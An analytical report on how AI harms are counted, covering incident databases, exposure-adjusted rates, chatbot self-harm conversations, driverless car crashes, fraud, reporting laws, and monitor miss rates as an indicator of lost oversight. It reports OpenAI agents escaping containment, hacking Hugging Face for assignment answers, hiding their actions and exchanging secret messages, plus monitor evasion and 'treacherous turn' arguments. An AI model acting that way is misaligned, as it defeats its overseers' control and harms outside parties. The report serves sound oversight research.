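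The *AI Incident Tracker* from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses the AI Incident Database's reports, so it isn't a separate third source, though people sometimes treat it as one. A language model assigns each incident to a type of risk and rates ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed the tracker's data from June 2026 in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. Of 1,498 incidents, 567 involved malicious people using AI, and only 24 fell under social, economic and environmental harm.

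| Project | Source of reports | Who classifies them | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | Entry numbers up to at least 1,697 |
| OECD monitor | Automated news search | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | A language model | 1,600 incidents |

The first total comes from the AI Incident Database's home page, the second from OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in November 2026, and the third from MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

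The OECD total is more than ten times as large as the others partly because its categories are broad. On 10 November 2026, the monitor listed the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs, which it linked to AI, as an incident. Its hazards included a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of company disclosures, removed the hazards and merged duplicate records, which left 6,129 incidents from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection.

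The MIT ratings also warrant caution. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on only 10 incidents.

### What a rising count mixes together

The most quoted series of incident counts comes from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's AI institute that uses the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) compiles the figures: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count grew by about 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

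Three things can push such a count up:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms can't be interpreted without knowing exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot or miles driven. Assuming the share of incidents reported stayed the same, a 55% rise in incidents between 2024 and 2025 would mean that harm per use fell by 22% if exposure doubled, but rose by 55% if exposure did not change.

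AI use certainly grew. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). But many incidents involve other systems, such as face recognition and driverless cars, and no single measure of exposure fits them all.

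Part of the rise also reflects closer media scrutiny, according to Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, who spoke to Booth for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor and two MIT researchers, list six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half the cases get through each stage, only 1.6% reach the database. Raising the pass rate at every stage from 50% to 60% would triple the count, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

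The editors' choices also affect the numbers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 from November to January in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local news. Another new entry concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the totals for past years change, since editors keep adding old events.

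The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they attract more attention. This share can fall without AI becoming safer, for example when newspapers print more about AI companies' profits. A change in the mix of incidents is also only weak evidence about harm, because it too depends on what journalists cover. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious users had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, but journalists may have lost interest in those two subjects.

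A sudden jump in incident counts can narrow the possible causes. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems lying or ignoring instructions, recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The number of people using AI is unlikely to have doubled in a month, so either the systems behaved worse, people gave them riskier work, or people became more likely to report incidents.

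There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a fault that recurs, or harms many people at once, is one incident or many. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers more than 8,000 people whom the chat service Discord reportedly banned by mistake. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, a chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour around the start of 2026, about four times the number of entries in the whole database. In September, Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. By comparison, Atherton's three-month batch had 11 entries in its group for agents and cybersecurity.

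A count of incidents can establish that a type of harm exists and set a minimum for how often it happens. Comparing one year with another requires an estimate of exposure.

### Chatbots and conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to make such an estimate for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Most of these harmful conversations presumably do not end in injury, so the estimate is closer to a count of precursor events than of deaths.

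The databases revealed little about the size of the problem. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the danger, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They therefore built an estimate from company figures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and multiplied:

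relevant conversations per week = weekly users × 0.15%

harmful conversations = relevant conversations × share of bad responses

The researchers took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of successive models, using 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October on.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
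| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, or 1.6 million, while the rate fell by almost half. Readers need both figures, because they would conclude from the number alone that chatbots had become more dangerous and might miss the increase if they saw only the rate.

The estimate assumes that every chatbot behaved like ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking. It may be wrong for companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. It also assumes that the 0.15% figure from October 2025 held for two years and that each person had one such conversation a week.

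Errors in the number of users affect the rate less than they affect the totals. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant ones by the share of bad responses, so the rate of harmful conversations among relevant ones is mostly just that share. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own products. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, in which chatbots probably do worse than usual, and published some of the results only as graphs or relative changes.

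The yearly totals also don't show how sharply the numbers changed within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were roughly 600,000 harmful conversations in July and about 130,000 in December, even though more people were using chatbots by then. If the assumptions are right, harmful conversations increased for most of the year and then fell quickly after OpenAI changed its models.

Mengesha and colleagues label the overall pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. They give this label a weight of 58.6%, with 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". To calculate the weights, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those ranges. Their weights imply that harm per exposure fell in about 82% of the draws and rose in about 14%.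 They subtract the smaller share from the larger and divide the result, about 68%, between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to the draws. The rest becomes "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that harm per exposure fell. They set the error factors by rough judgement, so the weights are less precise than the decimal places suggest.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The deaths that made this subject prominent are much harder to count. Williams and Scurrell describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024. They write that he had become dependent on an AI companion, which ignored his suicidal thoughts. Atherton's batch includes an allegation that OpenAI failed to intervene in conversations before Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025.

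A conversation log can show what a chatbot wrote but not what would have happened otherwise. A statistician could look for excess deaths, as in an epidemic, but suicide rates also change with the economy and access to health care. A few dozen additional deaths would be undetectable among the roughly 49,000 suicides in the United States each year.

Courts decide individual cases, so they do not need evidence of a national trend. Families have sued, claiming that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. McGregor mentions a settlement by Character.AI over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. A settlement compensates a family but usually leaves the cause undecided.

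Lawsuits can also reduce the evidence available. McGregor points out that lawyers suing a company may obtain its written record of harm, so the people who understand a failure best have a reason not to write it down. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to financial filings and found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of those incidents.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars come closest to having a proper harm rate. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the companies know how far their cars have driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 per million miles to about 5.4. They give the "mitigating" label a weight of 91% in this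 case.

Even here, outsiders do not know the exact mileage. For 2025, the researchers scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of all driverless miles, 49% and 68%. Using only the lower share would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only the higher one about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate fell with either estimate. But the regulator also relaxed the reporting rules for minor property damage in June 2025, which may account for part of the fall.

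A falling crash rate for self-driving cars does not show whether they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities, over 56.7 million miles to January 2025, and reported that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Studies like this have to adjust for the roads the cars use and for minor crashes that human drivers never report.

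Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Human drivers in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. Waymo announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven 200 million miles. By the rule of three, even zero deaths over that distance would rule out only rates above 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

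Crash statistics also leave out harm that involves no crash. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting in Austin. The incident appears in the AI Incident Database but would not count as a crash.

### Cyberattacks and fraud

Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many large financial companies had suffered data breaches through AI-enabled attacks, and concluded that they could not even tell whether the number was rising. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but the size of the company was unknown in most of the sector's breaches. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, so there is also no total number of attacks to compare the breaches with.

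The researchers assumed that by then almost every sophisticated attack on the sector used AI in some way. If so, a count of AI-enabled attacks is a count of attacks and cannot show how much damage AI adds.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks published reports, partly addresses this problem by grading the evidence. By 17 November 2026 it had listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. It lists AI use as confirmed in 146 of them. In 197 of the 289, AI only assisted a human attacker. According to the site, its data show what people noticed and wrote up, which may differ from what happened.

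Fraud figures vary even more with the rule for attributing cases to AI. In 2025 the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud. About 4,400 of them (6%) mentioned AI, but about 62,000 (85%) concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated images and voices. The lower figure is probably too low, because victims often cannot tell whether a voice was synthetic. Counting all 62,000 assumes that every fraud of this type used AI.

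### The Binance theft

One large crime shows how much can depend on attribution. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

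In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool. The other steps needed no AI. On this view, the theft is mainly evidence of the danger of giving AI tools access to valuable systems, and offers little evidence of what AI can do for attackers.

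People can accept all these facts and still disagree about how much of the $6.3 billion loss to blame on AI. If the thieves could not have succeeded without the AI tool, it was a necessary cause of the whole loss. If the sham interviews were also necessary, they caused the whole loss too, and the shares add up to more than 100%. If the thieves would have found another way in without the tool, AI may have caused none of the loss.

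The OECD's definition includes events in which the use of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, so the theft would probably count as one incident. Whether to count it would matter far more for an indicator measured in dollars. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI in 2025 that mentioned AI reported losses of $632 million, about a tenth of what the thieves took from Binance.

### What companies have to report

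Governments could replace some of this guesswork by requiring companies to report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that specifically required such reporting.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices | Deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
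| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Same definition as California | 72 hours |

Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions. The European one requires actual harm and leaves out near misses. California's covers four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer has to report the last of these, a precursor event, even if nobody is hurt. New York's legislature first passed a version based on actual or imminent large-scale harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1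 billion in damage, but later adopted California's definition.

California's law took effect in January 2026 as planned. New York's was due to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it in December 2025, but amendments moved the date to January 2027. The European duty was due to begin in August 2026, the date Santoro still gave in April. By then the European Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so the postponement would also delay the reports. Since August 2025, providers of the largest general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents.

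Very little of this information will reach the public. European companies report to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. California requires its emergency services office to publish an anonymized summary each year starting in 2027, but not the reports themselves.

American securities law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether those filings cover the risks involved in AI incidents. They matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news media. Public disclosure can change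 behaviour, and Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings.

The reporting laws would also miss most of the harm in the self-harm estimate. A chatbot's bad response to a suicidal user is not a critical safety incident in California. A death that followed would not usually count either, because the law's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws requires companies to publish how many such conversations occur, so outsiders still could not calculate a rate.

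McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents, such as stolen data and hijacked systems, because governments have long collected reports of software flaws and companies resist such reporting less. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting.

A single incident can lead to new rules without any statistics. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website. According to an OECD monitor entry from November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded by announcing an AI safety regulator, which will require companies to report incidents quickly.

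## Whether a measurable AI quantity could show damage before a disaster

Researchers measure what AI can do much more carefully than they measure the harm it causes. The best-known measures are scores of a system's capabilities and the computing power that goes into it. Both measure a driver of risk, and the companies responsible for that driver advertise its growth.

### Capability as a selling point

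Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a developer trains a model. A single chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, so developers run tens of thousands of chips together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That was roughly 25 times its estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers rarely publish the training compute of newer models.

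Benchmark scores have risen even faster. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much more capable it is. The ozone column similarly stopped tracking chlorine once nearly all the ozone in a layer was gone. Researchers then need a harder test, which starts a new series, whereas the carbon dioxide record has never needed replacing.

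A third measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in March 2025 that the best model had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about an hour, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. In November, METR estimated that models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

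AI companies have used all three kinds of number in their marketing, which oil companies do not do with their emissions. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 with its score on a bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers. xAI promoted Grok 3 as built with ten times the compute of earlier leading models, and Anthropic promoted Claude Sonnet 4.5 as able to stay focused on a complex task for more than 30 hours.

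Politicians can also treat capability as a measure of strength, as Kennedy's supporters did with missiles. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Someone who agrees with him will see a rising capability score as good news.

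A reader who infers danger from the FrontierMath score has to assume several further steps: someone gives a capable model access to computers or laboratories, the model or its user attempts something harmful, and the safeguards fail. The score doesn't show how likely any of these steps is, and people can also use the same ability to prove useful theorems.

### Five tests for a substitute

A number that showed damage from AI would be more useful as a warning if it passed five tests:

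- People see it as damage after little or no explanation.
- Investigators can establish AI's part in it.
- It happens often enough to form a rate.
- It lies on the path to the feared disaster. BP's injury rate failed this test before the Texas City explosion.
- It appears early enough for people to act on it.

Whether a measured quantity is on the path to disaster depends on which disaster people fear. In the table, the disaster is a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue something people do not want and nobody can stop them.

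| Candidate | Seen as damage | AI's part established | Frequent enough for a rate | On the path to loss of control | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Yes | For car crashes, but seldom for suicides | For car crashes, but not for chatbot deaths | Mostly no | Only for similar deaths |
| Fraud losses | Yes | Seldom | Yes | Mostly no | Only for fraud |
| Job losses | By workers, less so by employers | Seldom | Yes | No, unless control slips away through the economy | Only for unemployment, with a lag |
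| Deployed systems acting against instructions | If someone suffers from it | Usually, from logs | Yes, but exposure is unknown | Yes | Yes, if someone detects it |
| Loss of human oversight | Probably, after a short explanation | Yes, in controlled tests | Yes, because researchers can repeat the tests | Yes | Probably |

### Deaths, fraud and jobs

Deaths and injuries are the easiest indicators for the public to understand, but most of those recorded so far provide little evidence about loss of control. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD monitor. For each, they recorded the type of harm and the failure most directly involved. Harm occurred most often alongside misuse or failures of deployment or governance, rather than defects in the model.

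A weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues regard the software's mistake as ordinary. It became serious because nobody checked the alert before police responded.

These findings are provisional. The two people who coded the incidents agreed only moderately about the failures, scoring 0.67 when researchers usually want 0.80 for firm conclusions. News reports also seldom contain enough technical detail to rule out a fault in the model. But if the pattern holds, schools and companies could prevent many of these harms without making powerful models easier to control, just as the test ban reduced fallout without reducing the arsenals.

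Some deaths do expose weaknesses that matter more widely. Jiao and colleagues point out that a long relationship with a companion chatbot can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. A monitor that checks one message at a time would miss this danger, and it could also miss an AI agent that carried out a forbidden plan in many small, harmless-looking steps.

Deaths may also appear too late. Suppose investigators need 21 months to notice a pattern of deaths and trace it to a type of model. By then, the length of task that models can complete will have grown eightfold if it doubles every seven months, or 64-fold if it doubles every three and a half.

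Fraud is common and people recognize it as damage, but AI's share of it is very uncertain. AI may have played a part in 6% to 85% of the FBI's investment fraud complaints, depending on how AI involvement is counted. The amount of fraud also depends on the number and aims of criminals and on how well banks stop them. An AI system trying to escape control might need some of the same skills, such as impersonating people, but a rise in fraud would not show that any system was trying to escape.

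Job losses are similarly hard to attribute. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. If AI caused 20,000 of those losses, it would account for about 1%, too little to stand out from normal changes in the economy. Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a proposed bill that would make certain companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs every quarter to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. The companies would still have to decide which layoffs to attribute to AI. An executive might cite AI instead of weak sales, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of public anger.

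A count of lost jobs also partly measures AI capability, because it tends to rise as AI becomes able to do more of people's work. Employers who save on wages may welcome the increase.

Job losses matter more to people who expect humans to lose control gradually. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's labour. If AI replaced that labour, people could lose influence without any AI system rebelling. On this account, job losses would be only one step towards disaster, and some displaced workers would find other jobs.

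### Systems acting against instructions

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases that looked much more like a small loss of control. In one, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

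AI's role in such a case is much easier to establish than its role in a suicide, because the agents leave logs and messages. People can still argue about responsibility, since the agents were trying to complete a task that people had set. Someone could blame the instructions or the weak containment as much as the agents.

Most people would see the hacking of a company as damage. They may not see damage when an agent ignores an instruction but causes no harm, or when its developer catches it in time.

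Reported counts of AI incidents vary enormously. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in mid-September OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, along with a framework for future disclosures. Nine days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating a far larger set of cases. The two figures probably measure different things, since a company may pick a few instructive cases to publish, while investigators collect everything that might be a problem.

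Neither figure is a rate, because neither comes with a measure of exposure. The companies know roughly how many tasks their agents perform, so they could calculate a rate if they agreed on what to count.

Limiting the count to systems that customers already use would make it more comparable with other harm counts. But it would leave out the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an exercise, and other cases in which unreleased models hacked websites. A company may also use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. A better count would include every system with access to real computers and list deliberate tests separately.

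A count of recorded cases has a more serious weakness, because it depends on how many cases developers detect. Suppose agents act against instructions 1,000 times in one year and developers detect 60% of the cases. The next year there are 3,000 cases, but the agents hide them better and developers detect only 15%. The recorded total falls from 600 to 450 while the true number triples. Unlike deaths, this kind of misbehaviour can become harder to notice as whatever causes it becomes more skilful.

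Better reporting would help, and other dangerous industries offer a model for it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that those industries routinely monitor near misses, whereas AI has no widely used system for doing so. Even a good system could count only the near misses that people noticed.

These cases may already have influenced developers. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. If the incidents were the reason, they led a company to restrain the driver itself, at least temporarily, which no count of fraud or lost jobs is known to have done.

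### Oversight as a protective layer

People can oversee an AI system if they can tell what it is doing and can stop it. Developers rely on staff and other AI systems to check a model's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. If these checks stop working, people lose a protection before anyone is injured, which makes loss of oversight the candidate most like the ozone hole. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

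Researchers can measure part of this loss by creating the misbehaviour themselves. They tell a model to do something forbidden without being caught, repeat the test many times and count how often a monitor misses it:

miss rate = forbidden actions the monitor missed / all forbidden actions

The researchers arranged the forbidden actions, so they know how many there were, whereas nobody knows the total for misbehaviour in the real world. The researchers can also run as many trials as they need. For example, 50 misses in 1,000 independent trials give a miss rate of 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

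A small miss rate can still be dangerous when many systems are running. If m is the miss rate and n systems each attempt one forbidden action independently, the chance that at least one escapes notice is

1 − (1 − m)^n

For 100 systems, the chance of at least one miss is 63% with a miss rate of 1%, and more than 99% with a miss rate of 5%. The miss rate could therefore look reassuringly low on a graph long after it had stopped being safe.

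A simpler measure is the time between a breach and its discovery, which was nearly two weeks for the OpenAI agents. Another option is the share of problems that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents at cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents did not necessarily involve a system disobeying anyone, so the figure shows only that automated monitoring had large gaps.

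Loss of oversight is harder to use as an indicator than the ozone hole, partly because AI oversight has no natural baseline. NASA could define the hole by comparing ozone with earlier levels, but developers were building monitors while the models were improving, and many early systems had no monitors. A graph of oversight would need an artificial baseline, such as the performance of one fixed monitor against each new model.

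The measurement also depends on how realistic the test is, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would at work. If a model evades a monitor on request, the test shows that it can do so but not that it would choose to. The miss rate is therefore partly a measure of capability, but it also depends on how good the monitor is. If a model becomes better at hiding and the monitor improves just as much, the miss rate stays the same, whereas a plain capability score would rise.

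Nobody appears to have tested whether the public would see a rising miss rate as damage. Ozone loss could be explained in one sentence, and it may take about as much to explain that people are losing the ability to notice when AI breaks its rules. The lake experiments suggest that a yes-or-no measure would have more effect than a percentage. A chart could show, for each new model, whether a standard monitor caught every forbidden action. The chart would create the same illusion of a sudden change if performance had been declining gradually.

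Loss of oversight could be a more useful indicator than the ozone hole because a regulator could attribute a bad result to the company that developed the model, whereas nobody can divide the hole among countries. A law could forbid companies to release a model that evades a standard monitor too often, and that rate could then serve as both a warning and a legal limit. Companies would also have a reason to prepare their models for that particular test, so outside testers would have to keep changing the tasks.

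### Whether present harms foretell catastrophe

The fourth test, whether a number measures something on the path to disaster, has also long been disputed. Jiao and colleagues observe that public debate about AI often divides between current harms and long-range catastrophe. Those who stress current harms mostly do not present them as warnings of something worse.

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and neglected existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers. They blamed these harms on the people and companies that deploy AI. On this view, governments should prevent a wrongful arrest whether or not it foretells a catastrophe.

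Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published a statement in May 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He answered the charge that catastrophe is a distraction from present harms by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that one kind of harm predicts the other.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who doubt forecasts of AI catastrophe, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that small failures would come before large ones and help to prevent them. They reason that organizations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. A system that pursued its goals recklessly would therefore cause trouble on a small scale first, and its owners would fix it or stop using it. They treat deception, where a system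 only appears to behave well, as a separate engineering problem that developers can work on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that exception central to his case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines driverless vehicles and military drones that cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter systems are safer. But a system with goals of its own has a reason to behave well as long as people can shut it down. He calls its later change of behaviour a "treacherous turn". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that methods which work on systems too weak to take over may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. If they and Bostrom are right, a falling count of harm would not be reassuring.

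A sceptic can object that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because good and bad behaviour both count as signs of danger. Bostrom's supporters can answer that they distrust only good behaviour as evidence of safety. They could accept other evidence, such as an understanding of how a model makes its decisions, or monitors that still work despite a model's best attempts to defeat them.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents tried to conceal their cheating and failed, so at least some systems attempt deception before they are good at it. This is evidence against the strongest version of Bostrom's argument, in which the first visible misbehaviour comes too late. But researchers can learn only about failed attempts. The agents were also trying to finish an assignment, not to take control of anything, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of a reckless system better than Bostrom's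 picture of a patient one.

The evidence so far supports treating misbehaviour as a warning and its absence as weak reassurance. It gives much less reason to expect fraud losses or traffic injuries to predict a loss of control. The miss rate avoids some of the dispute because measuring it does not require a model to misbehave of its own accord.

### An inquiry into incidents and a ban on traits

American politicians and regulators have already acted on both kinds of indicator. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from several chatbot companies. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) described the inquiry as a sign that the administration was taking the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that two of the families had sued Character.AI and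 OpenAI. A few deaths were enough to prompt the inquiry, although nobody had established their cause or could calculate a rate.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry is based mainly on AI systems acting against instructions. It began in the summer, and a spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands are more than 50 pages long and cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

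The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. Under federal law, an unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. An agent that hacks another company may not injure any consumer. But if a company had told customers that its safeguards worked while its own records showed otherwise, investigators might have a case for deception without having to prove that the incident could have grown into a disaster.

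An inquiry of this kind examines what has already happened at particular companies and does not limit how capable the next model can be. According to Curi, the administration also announced a rule in October requiring companies to report incidents to it immediately. That rule could supply the missing counts of misbehaviour if the government published them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would limit capability directly, but it has not become law. The sponsors justified it with that summer's incidents, including the breach at OpenAI. Sanders also warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The OECD monitor logged news of the proposal as a separate entry, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), so a political reaction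 to AI incidents added to the monitor's total.

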